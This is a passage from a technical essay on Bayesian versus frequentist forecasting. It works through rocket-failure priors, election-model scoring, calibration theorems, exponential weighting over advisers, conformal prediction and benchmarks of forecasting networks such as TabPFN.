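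The Bayes factor is harder to defend on power. In the second simulation, the group sequential test detected 99.6% of real effects, compared with 94.1% for the Bayes factor with a simple prior and 89.9% with the best possible empirical prior. With the Bayes factor, however, the company doesn't have to fix a maximum sample size in advance. That is valuable if nobody knows how long an experiment will last, but a company that always runs its tests for two or three weeks gains little from it.

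## The case for Bayesian methods in forecasting

Spotify can usually run another experiment if it wants more data, but a forecaster often has to give a probability now, from whatever information exists. The argument that forecasters should use Bayesian methods has five premises:

1. People who use a forecast face different costs, so they need a probability and not a verdict.
2. Many events have no long series of repetitions.
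3. Much of the relevant information lies outside the data.
4. Forecasters must revise their forecasts as news comes in.
5. Outcomes show who forecast well, so a bad prior doesn't stay hidden.

### Twenty launches without a failure

Suppose a rocket has flown 20 times without failing, and a forecaster wants the probability that the next launch will fail. A convenient prior is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which acts like a record of a earlier failures and b earlier successes. After the 20 successes, the forecast probability of failure is a/(a + b + 20). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). A forecaster who knows that about one in ten launches of similar rockets fails might use Beta(1, 9).

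| Method | Next launch fails | At least one of the next ten fails |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 0 |
| Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½) | 1/42, or 0.024 | 0.18 |
| Prior from similar rockets, Beta(1, 9) | 1/30, or 0.033 | 0.26 |
| Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | 1/22, or 0.045 | 0.32 |
| 95% upper confidence bound | at most 0.139 | at most 0.78 |

The observed frequency describes the record correctly but is a terrible forecast, since anyone who believed it would insure the next launch for nothing.

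The confidence bound is about 14%, the failure rate at which 20 launches in a row would succeed only 5% of the time (0.861²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true failure rate is, so it suits a safety authority that wants a cautious limit and doesn't trust the manufacturer's prior. It is less useful to an insurer, who would lose customers by charging 14% for a risk that is probably much smaller.

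The insurer can use one of the Bayesian figures as a price, but that price can nearly double, from 1/42 to 1/22, depending on the prior. With no failures in the data, the numerator of a/(a + b + 20) comes entirely from the prior. More launches without a failure only partly fix this. After 200 of them, the uniform prior gives 1/202 and the prior from similar rockets gives 1/210, but the Jeffreys prior gives 1/402. A forecaster using the Jeffreys prior would still charge about half as much as the other two, even though all three would call the rocket very safe.

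### Different users, different thresholds

Suppose a satellite's owner can insure it for 4% of its value. If the owner cares only about average cost, insurance is worth buying when the probability of failure is above 4%. The owner should buy it if the forecast probability is 1/22 and decline it if the forecast is 1/30. With a 2% premium the owner should buy insurance under either forecast, and with a 10% premium the owner should decline it under both.

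A test can't replace these probabilities. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the failure rate is 5% or more, and α is 0.05. A rocket that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of 20 clean launches, so the test doesn't reject the null hypothesis after 20. Rejecting it would take 59. An owner can't use "not rejected" to compare the risk with a premium. Someone could design a separate test for each owner, but choosing the right cutoff for an owner's costs requires prior odds, as it did for the hospital.

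A verdict also doesn't show how far a result might vary. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025), a post on Gelman's blog, objects to the claim that forecasters in 2024 had predicted a very close presidential election. The forecast it defends gave each side an even chance but allowed for a wide range of results. Polls typically miss by about three points, and a miss of that size could let one candidate win all seven battleground states, so someone who planned only for a close result had misunderstood the forecast.

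The first premise is therefore sound, but it is a reason to give probabilities rather than to use a prior. A frequentist can also give a probability for the next launch, although the obvious plug-in estimate here is zero.

### Predictors that miss the threshold

Using accept–reject rules to build a forecasting model can also make its forecasts worse. Suppose an election forecaster estimates that each extra percentage point of income growth adds 1.5 points to the governing party's vote, with a standard error of 1 point. The estimate isn't significant at the 5% level, so the forecaster follows a common rule and drops income growth from the model. This is equivalent to assuming that its effect is exactly zero, although a true effect of 3 points would fit the data just as well. If growth is two points above average this year, dropping it lowers the party's forecast vote by three points.

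The table shows how much accuracy this rule loses across many such predictors whose true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero. Each entry is the average squared error in the effects the forecaster uses, measured in squared standard errors. Each column assumes a different spread (standard deviation) of the true effects.

| Rule | Spread of half a standard error | Spread of one | Spread of two |
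|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every estimate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drop every predictor | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Keep only estimates significant at 5% | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| Bayesian estimate with the correct spread | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Halve every estimate | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

The significance rule is never the best, and in the last column it is worse than keeping every predictor. Its 5% threshold limits how often someone reports an effect that doesn't exist, but a forecaster is trying to predict accurately. Leaving out a predictor improves a forecast only if its true effect is smaller than one standard error, and a predictor with a larger effect can easily miss the threshold.

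The Bayesian estimate pulls each effect towards zero by an amount that depends on the prior. The last row shows the results for a Bayesian who always assumes a spread of one standard error and therefore halves every estimate. That assumption is wrong in two of the three columns, but halving still has a lower error than the significance rule in both. It does much worse when the spread is three standard errors, with an error of 2.5 compared with 1.45 for the significance rule.

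Frequentists have their own methods of pulling estimates towards zero, so this argument is stronger against significance thresholds than it is for priors. Election forecasters also choose predictors in other ways. *How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress* (2024), which models US House elections, removes parts of its model one at a time and keeps those that improve forecasts for elections left out of the fitting.

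### Events that happen once

A forecaster's long run can consist of different events, just as Neyman's can consist of different experiments. A frequentist can therefore give a probability for the 2020 presidential election, although Bayesians object that it happened only once. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, judges forecasters by their calibration. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on various days, it should rain on about 30% of them, however much the days differ.

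Dawid (1985) shows in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that if two sequences of forecasts for the same events both pass a strict enough calibration test, they must eventually agree. One can then treat the agreed probabilities as objective, relative to the information used. Forecasters need probabilities for one-off events, but this doesn't show that those probabilities must be degrees of belief.

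### Polls, fundamentals and news

The case for a prior is stronger when a forecaster has useful knowledge from outside the main data. *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election* (Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris, 2020) describes a model built for *The Economist*. The model first predicts the vote from "fundamentals" such as income growth, the president's approval rating and whether the president is running again. This prediction is the prior for election day, and the model updates it daily with new polls. Few states have a poll every day, so the model assumes that opinion in similar states moves together.

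In a simplified example, the fundamentals predict 54% of the vote for a candidate, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the polls indicate 52%, with a standard deviation of 2. Weighting each by one over its squared standard deviation gives 52.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The candidate's chance of a majority is then 94%, compared with 84% from the polls alone. This week's posterior becomes next week's prior. If next week's polls indicate 50%, again with a standard deviation of 2, the chance falls to 89%. The forecaster can repeat this update every day without the corrections that repeated tests need.

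This arithmetic assumes that each week's polls err independently, but often they don't. In 2016, polls in important Midwestern states failed to adjust properly for the people who didn't respond, so adding more polls mostly repeated the same mistake. Heidemanns and colleagues therefore include shared polling errors in their model. Fitted to the 2016 polls, the model still overestimates Hillary Clinton's support in those states, but they say it avoids the excessive certainty of a simple polling average.

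They also acknowledge that the model has many parameters and relatively few polls, which makes it sensitive to the priors, the choice of predictors and the assumed links between states. Bayes' theorem can use only the kinds of news that a model allows for, and theirs did not allow for a new Covid outbreak in late October, the death of a candidate or large numbers of uncounted postal votes. In a comment printed with Dawid's 1982 paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane says that stating a complete prior would mean anticipating every future discovery and how much it would matter, which is "beyond human possibility as a practical matter". Betting markets can react to any news. According to a *New York Times* analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), they did better than forecasts near the end of the 2026 midterm campaign, though not for most of it.

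### How quickly scores expose a bad prior

Scores eventually expose bad priors, but that can take much longer than the satellite owner has to decide about insurance. Suppose two forecasters judge many rockets with the same record, one giving each a failure probability of 1/22 and the other 1/30. If one of them is exactly right, the expected difference in their logarithmic scores takes about 1,000 launches to reach the equivalent of a likelihood ratio of 8 in that forecaster's favour.

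Elections appear to provide more evidence, because a presidential election has 51 results, counting the District of Columbia. *Scoring 2020 U.S. Presidential Election Predictions* (2020) adds up base-2 logarithmic scores for forecasts made the day before the vote. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Forecaster | All 51 results | Twelve competitive states |
|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | −7.51 | −7.36 |
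| FiveThirtyEight (a forecasting site) | −9.24 | −7.89 |
| PredictIt (a betting market) | −12.14 | −7.40 |

Adding the scores like this treats the states as independent. A reader commenting on the post instead scored the probability that each model gave to the whole map. *The Economist* then gets −7.84 and FiveThirtyEight −9.03, or probabilities of about 1 in 230 and 1 in 520. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 2.3, which is weak evidence that one model is better. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood argue more generally that results from many states provide only limited information about a forecaster's accuracy, because forecasts for different states are correlated.

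The 2026 midterms added little evidence. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, reports that *The Economist* gave the Democrats a 92–93% chance of winning the House and about an even chance of winning the Senate. They won both. *The Economist*'s Brier score was 0.005 for the House and somewhere between 0.13 and 0.23 for the Senate. Morris, who now runs a competing forecast, gave 98% and 79% and so scored better on both. But calling both victories certain would have earned a perfect score of zero, so scores from two results mainly reward confidence in the winning side. Morris also writes, incorrectly, that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score 0. A forecaster who says 79% for events that happen 79% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has an average score of 0.17.

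*Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast*, another post on Gelman's blog, reports that when the *Economist* team applied its model to the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections, nearly 10% of state results fell outside the model's 95% intervals. Some were three or four standard deviations from the prediction. *Concerns with our Economist election forecast* suggests that the errors might be better described by a distribution that makes large misses more likely than a bell curve does, although the team had found that changing the distribution made little difference when Biden's chance was about 85%.

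Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that because calibration is hard to check, incentives may affect the forecasts people publish, especially how much uncertainty they state. The fifth premise therefore holds much better for daily rain forecasts than for presidential elections or rockets.

### Sixty-one surprises

US House elections are a better test because they fill 435 seats every two years. *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once* (Ebanks, Katz and King, 2023) compares two models on 10,778 district contests between 1954 and 2020. Each forecast uses no data from the election it predicts.

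The standard model predicts a district's vote from its previous vote, the incumbent and a few other facts, and assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. The new model is Bayesian and estimates 3,567 unknown quantities. It adds a national swing that moves all districts together in a given year, and replaces the bell curve with a distribution that allows for large local surprises. One such surprise came in 2006, when the Republican leader Tom DeLay resigned after an indictment, too late for the party to put another name on the ballot in his safe Texas district. A Democrat won the seat by more than eight points.

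| Test | Expected if the model is right | Standard model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results outside the 99.99% interval, of 10,778 | about 1 | 61 | 1 |
| National median outside the 95% interval, of 27 elections | about 1.4 | 20 | 0 |

The median in the second row is the Democratic vote share in the middle seat when all House seats are ranked by that share. The standard model does badly on the median mainly because it treats districts as independent, which implies that their errors cancel. The new model's intervals are about five times as wide as the standard model's for the median, but only about 1.4 times as wide for single districts. No misses in 27 elections is compatible with correct 95% intervals, which would produce that record about a quarter of the time. The new model's probabilities that a race will be close are also well calibrated, whereas the standard model's become less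 so as the probability rises.

This is an impressive record for a Bayesian forecasting system, but it is retrospective. Ebanks and colleagues chose the new features knowing which past elections the old model had forecast badly. In *ElectIt*, Ebanks, Katz and King have since published forecasts ahead of the November 2026 House and Senate races. They also made their data and methods public and promised to report on the model's performance once all the races were decided.

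The improvement came mostly from better assumptions about elections, not from Bayes' theorem. A Bayesian model with independent districts and bell-curve errors would have been as overconfident as the standard model.

### What a coherent forecaster expects

Unfortunately, that Bayesian would also have expected to be well calibrated. Dawid proved in 1982 that this is true of every coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose someone forecasts rain every day, and let each day's error be the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast. According to the forecaster's own probabilities:

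1. The expected error is zero whatever has happened so far, because the forecast is the probability of rain given everything the forecaster knows.
2. Errors on different days are therefore uncorrelated, and each has a variance of at most ¼.
3. The average of n errors then has a variance of at most 1/(4n). After 1,000 days its standard deviation is below 0.016, and it keeps shrinking towards zero.

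Dawid's theorem is stronger than this sketch. The forecaster assigns probability one to the average error going to zero, even on a selected set of days, provided each day is selected before its outcome is known. One such set is all days with a forecast near 30%.

The theorem is about what forecasters expect and doesn't guarantee that they will be right. Kadane imagines someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. This person is coherent and expects perfect calibration, but will probably be wrong within days.

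Dawid thought the theorem was a problem for coherence. Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's temperature, and 80 of the next 100 days are warmer than their medians. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, each day was an independent fair coin toss, so the chance of at least 80 warmer days was less than one in a billion. The sensible response is to raise future medians, but the original probabilities already specified how to respond to every possible sequence of temperatures, so adjusting them again is incoherent. The forecaster has given probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run, which no realistic person would do.

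Kadane was less troubled because, in his view, the theorem means only that forecasters expect to eventually learn everything that can be learned about tomorrow's rain, and no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about the infinite future. This preserves coherence as a logical ideal, but it doesn't help someone whose last 100 forecasts were too low.

### Weather that defies the forecast

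Dawid wondered whether some prior might be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none is. His proof supposes that, whatever probability the forecaster gives, the actual probability of rain is different.

In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot gives a simpler version in which each day's weather depends on the forecast. It snows if the stated probability of snow is below 0.5, and not otherwise, so the forecasts are miscalibrated. Belot also shows that, in a topological sense of "typical", every forecasting system fails this simple kind of calibration on typical sequences.

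This objection applies to frequentist forecasters as well, because the argument works against any rule that turns past data into a probability. Real weather also doesn't change in response to forecasts. Belot agrees that the argument poses no special problem for pragmatic Bayesian statisticians. The result is more awkward for philosophers who think rationality requires coherence, since a coherent forecaster must be certain of succeeding at a task where success is rare among the logical possibilities.

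### Confidence in the best wrong model

A more practical danger is that every model a Bayesian considers may be wrong. Suppose a doctor thinks a drug's response rate must be either 0.5 or 0.8, and gives each a prior probability of one half. The true rate is 0.65, and 650 of the next 1,000 patients respond. The likelihood ratio is about four million to one in favour of 0.5. The doctor becomes almost certain that the rate is 0.5 and gives the next patient a 50% chance of responding, even though 65% of the 1,000 patients responded.

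This happens because Bayes' theorem only compares the hypotheses it is given. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a forum essay, points out that when none of them is true, the posterior concentrates on the one closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Aitchison used as a loss. More data narrow the posterior without improving the model. The essay adds that the posterior's intervals can then have the wrong coverage.

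A uniform prior over all response rates would solve the doctor's problem, giving a forecast of 651/1,002, or 0.65. But larger models can still leave something out. Dawid considers a forecaster who assumes that days are independent, with an unknown chance of rain. Suppose it rains on half of all days, but on 80% of the days that follow rain. The forecaster ends up forecasting 50% every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall but much too low after a wet day, and no amount of data will correct them because the model can't represent rain on one day making rain more likely on the next.

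### Is checking a model frequentist?

Bayesians usually reply that forecasters should check their models and replace those that fail. Dawid credits the statistician George Box with a 1980 version of this view, in which scientists build a series of Bayesian models, test each against data and discard it when it no longer seems to describe reality. Gelman and Cosma Shalizi develop a similar view in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010). They think that treating Bayesian inference as a way to find the probability that a theory is true has done real harm, because people then compare models without checking whether any of them fits.

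Their main tool is the posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data sets simulated from the fitted model. For the doctor who is certain that the rate is 0.5, simulated groups of 1,000 patients would have about 500 responders, with a standard deviation of 16. The real group had 650, more than nine standard deviations away, so the model fails the check. The rain forecaster's model would pass a check on the total number of wet days but fail one on the number of wet days that follow other wet days, because a check finds faults only in the feature it examines.

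These checks borrow a lot from frequentist statistics. They depend on data that might have occurred but didn't, which violates the likelihood principle. Like Fisher's significance test, they need no alternative hypothesis. Dawid says that rejecting a forecaster's probabilities in this way is "close to classical hypothesis testing". In *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), one contributor reports that Gelman regards his own Bayesian philosophy as essentially error-statistical, the term for Mayo's approach.

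These checks differ from Neyman–Pearson tests. Gelman and Shalizi often compare the simulated and real data by eye, with no fixed α, to find out how to expand the model rather than to decide whether to accept it. Robert and Rousseau include checking the fit as the third stage of every Bayesian analysis, after formulating a model and fitting it.

A stricter Bayesian could instead calculate a Bayes factor against a larger model, but someone has to think of that model first, and usually they look for one only after a check fails. Bayesian forecasters therefore need a frequentist kind of reasoning to discover that all their hypotheses are wrong. Dawid accepted this but warned that the new model might not be better calibrated than the old one. Ebanks and colleagues could show that theirs was better because they could count its misses across thousands of elections.

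## Forecasting methods that need no prior, and how they compare

Some forecasting methods are designed around counting misses, a frequentist way to judge a forecaster. They need no prior and don't accept or reject hypotheses. Some limit how much worse a forecaster can do than the best available adviser, and others limit how often an interval misses the outcome. These methods are much more serious alternatives to Bayesian forecasting than the Neyman–Pearson test is.

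### A thousand advisers at the races

In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt imagines betting on horses after seeing how other people bet. He says a bettor who knows nothing about horses can still be sure of doing almost as well, over many races, as whoever turns out to be the best of these people, even if they copy one another. The method comes from online learning, the study of forecasts made one after another with feedback after each.

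Suppose a bettor has N advisers, each of whom loses between 0 and 1 on every race. The bettor starts with equal weights on the advisers and splits each stake among their bets in proportion to the current weights. After every race, the bettor multiplies each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a fixed learning rate. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) traces this rule, called exponential weighting, to papers from 1990 and 1994.

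The guarantee limits the bettor's excess loss, which is the bettor's total loss minus the best adviser's. The proof tracks the sum of all the weights.

1. The sum starts at N. It can't end below e^(−η × best adviser's total loss), because that adviser's weight is part of it.
2. Each race multiplies the sum by at most e^(−η × bettor's loss + η²/8). This is a standard inequality for losses between 0 and 1.
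3. After T races, e^(−η × best adviser's total loss) is therefore at most N × e^(−η × bettor's total loss + Tη²/8).

Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

excess loss ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8

The best choice of η is √(8 ln N/T), which makes the limit √((T/2) ln N). *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this theorem from a 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi.

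With 1,000 advisers and 10,000 races, the bettor loses at most 186 more than the best adviser, or 0.019 a race. With a billion advisers, the limit rises only to 322, or 0.032 a race. The proof uses no assumption about how the results arise, so the limit holds whether the races are independent, related or fixed by someone who wants the bettor to lose.

The guarantee is only relative to the best adviser, however, so if that adviser loses 0.6 a race, the bettor may lose 0.619. It also compares the bettor with a single adviser followed throughout, which may be a poor standard if different advisers do well in different years. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) extends the comparison to sequences that switch advisers, but the limit on the bettor's extra loss rises with the number of switches.

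*adversarial bandit is not statistics problem*, a post on Chris Stucchio's website, objects that outwitting an opponent who controls the data is game theory, not statistics. Horses don't respond to one person's bets, so a worst-case guarantee may be more cautious than the bettor needs. But the guarantee also holds for ordinary data, and someone who doubts every available model of the races may want it. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, treat forecasting as a game. They survey methods that make each forecast by correcting past mistakes, whatever outcomes occur.

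### When the rule is Bayesian updating

Suppose the advisers state probabilities, and each adviser's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to what happened. With η equal to 1, e^(−loss) is that probability. Each adviser's weight is then the product of the probabilities the adviser gave to all the results so far, which is the adviser's likelihood. The weights are therefore the posterior probabilities of a Bayesian who began with a uniform prior over the advisers, and the weighted average of the advisers' probabilities is the Bayesian prediction.

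This loss has no upper limit, so the earlier theorem doesn't apply, but a simpler argument gives a better guarantee. With equal starting weights, the Bayesian's probability for the whole series of results is the average of the N advisers' probabilities. That average is at least 1/N of the best adviser's probability, so the Bayesian's total excess loss is at most ln N. For 1,000 advisers this is 6.9, however many rounds there are. With unequal starting weights, the limit is ln(1/w), where w is the best adviser's starting weight. This is 2.3 for a weight of 0.1 and 13.8 for one in a million. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) proves a similar bound for other losses and any starting weights, which act as a prior.

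A frequentist can therefore recommend Bayesian updating without believing the prior or assuming that any adviser is right. When 650 of 1,000 patients responded, the doctor who considered only response rates of 0.5 and 0.8 had a total loss within 0.7 of the better hypothesis's, but about 46 more than that of someone who predicted 0.65 every time. Adding 0.65 as a third hypothesis would have saved about 45 and raised the limit on the excess loss only from 0.7 to 1.1. Forecasters who worry that all their models are wrong can therefore add many more with only a small increase in this limit, but they still have to think of those models themselves.

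Steinhardt notes that different loss functions lead to different rules. For the Brier score, the weighted average works with η = ½, and the bound in *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* becomes 2 ln N, or 13.8 for 1,000 advisers. This is not ordinary Bayesian updating, because the weights are not the advisers' likelihoods.

Yudkowsky replied to Steinhardt's essay that Bayesianism is a background theory, not a toolbox, and should explain why any good method works. In his view, a theory of knowledge would be discredited if it gave a wrong answer even with unlimited computing power and good prior knowledge. Steinhardt answered that he had once held much the same view but gave it up because it was not the most productive way to look at the world. He added that a tool can be extremely useful without being a universal standard.

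The logarithmic case supports Yudkowsky, since the rule with the guarantee is Bayes' theorem. The Brier case supports him less clearly. A Bayesian could derive those weights by assuming that rain, counted as 0 or 1, equals the forecast plus bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1. But that assumption is absurd, and the proof about excess loss, not the assumption, explains why the rule works.

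*On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, an online dialogue, ends with its two participants agreeing that Bayesianism strictly applies only when computation is unlimited, whereas frequentism can describe algorithms that people can run. One participant classifies methods that compare many "experts" against each other as frequentist. By that definition, Bayesian updating over a thousand experts is both Bayesian and frequentist.

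### Ninety-nine past errors

Conformal prediction puts an interval around the forecast of any formula. Suppose a clinic has a formula that predicts a patient's blood pressure after a month on a drug. It also has records of 99 patients whom it did not use to build the formula. The procedure, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out in general form, gives a 95% interval in four steps:

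1. Predict the blood pressure of each of the 99 patients.
2. Record the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
3. Sort the errors and find the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 14 points.
4. Predict the next patient's blood pressure and give an interval of 14 points either side.

The interval contains the outcome if the new patient's error is no more than 14. If the 100 patients are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, which gives the interval 95% coverage. With fewer than 19 past errors, no finite interval can guarantee that coverage.

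The argument holds for any formula, whether it is a Bayesian model, a neural network or a bad guess, and a worse formula only makes the interval wider. *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes* (2025) confirms this in simulations, where conformal intervals had close to their intended 90% coverage whether or not the underlying model was right. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) contrasts this with Bayesian intervals, which can easily cover too little or too much when the model is wrong.

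The reasoning closely resembles that of a randomisation test. In the eight-patient trial, drawing lots made all 70 assignments equally probable. The clinic's guarantee similarly requires all 100 ranks to be equally probable, but nobody draws lots to decide which patient comes next. Trial investigators can create the condition their guarantee requires, but forecasters usually have to assume it.

The 95% is also an average in two ways. First, it is an average over the sets of 99 patients that the clinic might have had. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) gives the distribution of coverage across these sets. With 99 past errors, coverage has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, and about one clinic in forty would get intervals with true coverage below 90%.

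Second, it averages over easy and difficult cases. An interval of 14 points might contain the outcome for 99% of patients with steady blood pressure and 91% of those with erratic blood pressure. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) reports a simulation in which fixed-width intervals had the right coverage overall but contained the outcome too often when uncertainty was low and not often enough when it was high. Methods that adjusted the width to the case did better. A clinic that knows which patients are erratic can also set intervals for that group from its past forecast errors for them.

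Conformal prediction doesn't give an insurer the probability it needs. In the example of the rocket with 20 clean launches, if launches are exchangeable, a single failure in 21 launches is equally likely to be any of them, so at most one rocket in 21 will have 20 clean launches and then fail. That figure counts all rockets, including those that failed earlier. The insurer needs the failure rate among rockets that already have 20 clean launches, which may be much higher. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* proves that conformal and Bayesian prediction agree only in exceptional cases, and that common conformal procedures can't be extended into one coherent system of probabilities as new data arrive.

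### When the past stops being a guide

Time series are not exchangeable, since this month's sales usually depend on last month's. Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, tested several methods on monthly sales and found that a version of the four-step procedure, adapted to forecast several months ahead, still reached its 90% target, with the most efficient intervals.

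A sudden change is more serious. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), most methods had close to 90% coverage on stable simulated series. When the average of the series jumped, the ordinary method's coverage fell to about 84%, because it based its interval widths on errors from before the jump.

Several adaptive methods kept coverage near 90%. A simple one widens the interval by nine small steps after a miss and narrows it by one step after a hit. The width can settle only if about one forecast in ten misses, so the long-run coverage corrects itself. The forecaster may still have a run of misses just after the change.

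The pandemic was a more realistic test. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines eight supply-chain prediction tasks whose later data come from February to July 2020. Coverage fell by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others. Standard checks detected a change in all eight but were poor at predicting which would fail. Heavy reliance on one input was a better warning, and its correlation with the loss of coverage was 0.83.

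### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests compare methods without first settling which theory is right. In the M competitions, founded by Spyros Makridakis, entrants see the early part of many series and forecast the rest. The top two entries in the M4 contest of 2018 and the winner of the M5 contest of 2020 did not depend on a stated prior. M4 used 100,000 series. Its winner combined exponential smoothing, which gives more weight to recent observations, with a neural network, and the runner-up combined several standard methods using weights learned for each series. M5 used Walmart sales, and its winner averaged models built from decision trees.

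Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, updated the M4 comparison by adding networks that forecast series they were never trained on. These include TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026 after training it on more than a trillion observations, and TiRex, which is about a tenth of its size. The classical methods include ARIMA, which predicts a series from its own past values and forecast errors. Its automatic version uses tests to choose part of the model.

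The table gives the average error on 1,000 monthly M4 series when each method uses only the most recent part of the history. An error of 1 equals the average error from predicting each month in the full history using the value from a year earlier.

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.929 |
| Average of three classical methods | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.929 |
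| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.939 |

With the full history, the methods are nearly equally accurate, though the four best M4 entries from 2018 have lower errors than all of the new networks on the contest's combined measure. The networks are more accurate only when there is little data. A good prior also helps most when data is scarce, and training on a trillion earlier observations gives a network something much like a prior, although no one specified it explicitly. Some of the M4 data may have been in the training material, which would make the networks look more accurate than they are.

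Ebrahim and El-Kotory avoided that problem by simulating 7,200 new series from nine known processes, and they fixed their main analysis in advance. Over 12 steps, TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given process and series length, whereas every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error for some combination of process and length. Automatic ARIMA failed worst on seasonal series with only two years of data. With four or more years of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, it was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3.

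What TimesFM-3 learned in training can also make its forecasts worse. When a simulated series levelled off near 200, it predicted a fall to 128 over the next 48 steps. It had an average error of 0.607 on 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after its documented training data ended. Automatic ARIMA had an average error of 0.540 on the same series, but the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the difference came from series where TimesFM-3 extended a recent movement too far, such as the interest-rate cuts of 2024.

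### A network that imitates Bayes

TabPFN makes the prior explicit again. It is a neural network that reads a table of examples, such as patients' records and outcomes, and predicts the outcome for new rows. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*, 2025) describes it.

To train a network for the ten-patient trial, a programmer draws a response rate from a uniform prior, simulates eleven patients at that rate, and gives the network the first ten results. The network outputs a probability that the eleventh patient responds, and the programmer adjusts the network to improve its logarithmic score. After many repetitions with new rates, the network scores best by outputting 0.75 for eight responders, because the eleventh patient responds in 75% of such simulated groups. This is the Bayesian prediction, obtained without working out an integral.

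TabPFN's developers used far more varied simulated tables, which they generated with random causal models and neural networks. *Position* (2025) argues that networks like TabPFN will come to dominate Bayesian prediction. It reports that on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in five seconds than any rival method after four hours of tuning.

In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) trained a network of this kind on a prior simple enough to allow a very accurate, though slow, Bayesian calculation. The network's predictions were very close to those from the calculation. Most of the remaining error came from a small share of cases, probably ones that are rare under the prior. Separately trained networks also disagreed about some real cases, and more training data reduced the disagreement only slightly. Averaging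 the predictions of eight networks improved the logarithmic score by roughly 2 to 3% in most comparisons.

Even when TabPFN accurately imitates Bayesian prediction, errors in its prior carry over into its predictions. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) points out that TabPFN's predictions are optimal and well calibrated only for tasks that its simulated tables represent adequately. Those tables may not adequately represent a lender's customers.

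*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compares TabPFN with Gaussian processes, both at default settings. Gaussian processes are a Bayesian method with an explicit prior over functions, and the prior used here favours smooth curves. The table shows results for two test functions with ten inputs and little noise. The score adds the width of a 95% interval to a penalty when the true value falls outside it, so lower is better.

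| Function | Training examples | Gaussian process | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 100 | 0.111 | 2.460 |
| Griewank | 400 | 0.033 | 0.469 |
| Rosenbrock | 100 | 2.206 | 2.084 |
| Rosenbrock | 400 | 1.588 | 0.500 |

On the Griewank function, which suits the Gaussian process's prior, the Gaussian process scores about 22 times better than TabPFN with 100 examples. On the Rosenbrock function, TabPFN scores better and improves much faster as data are added. Johnson and colleagues conclude that Gaussian processes often do better when data are scarce, and that TabPFN often does better on complex problems with enough data.

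TabPFN has also done well against methods not designed for Bayesian prediction. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) used it to classify numerical summaries that other networks had produced from material such as images and text. Across 22,820 evaluations, TabPFN had the best average rank on both the logarithmic score and a direct measure of calibration. This is good evidence that training for Bayesian prediction can produce useful probabilities on real data, even data very different from the tables TabPFN's developers had in mind.

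### Twelve methods outside their training range

Most of these tests use new cases that resemble the old ones. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, deliberately made them different. They compared 12 methods, including Gaussian processes, Bayesian neural networks, ensembles and conformal prediction, on seven engineering data sets. Each method had to produce 95% intervals under three conditions:

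- The new cases came from the same range as the training data.
- The new cases leaned towards one end of that range.
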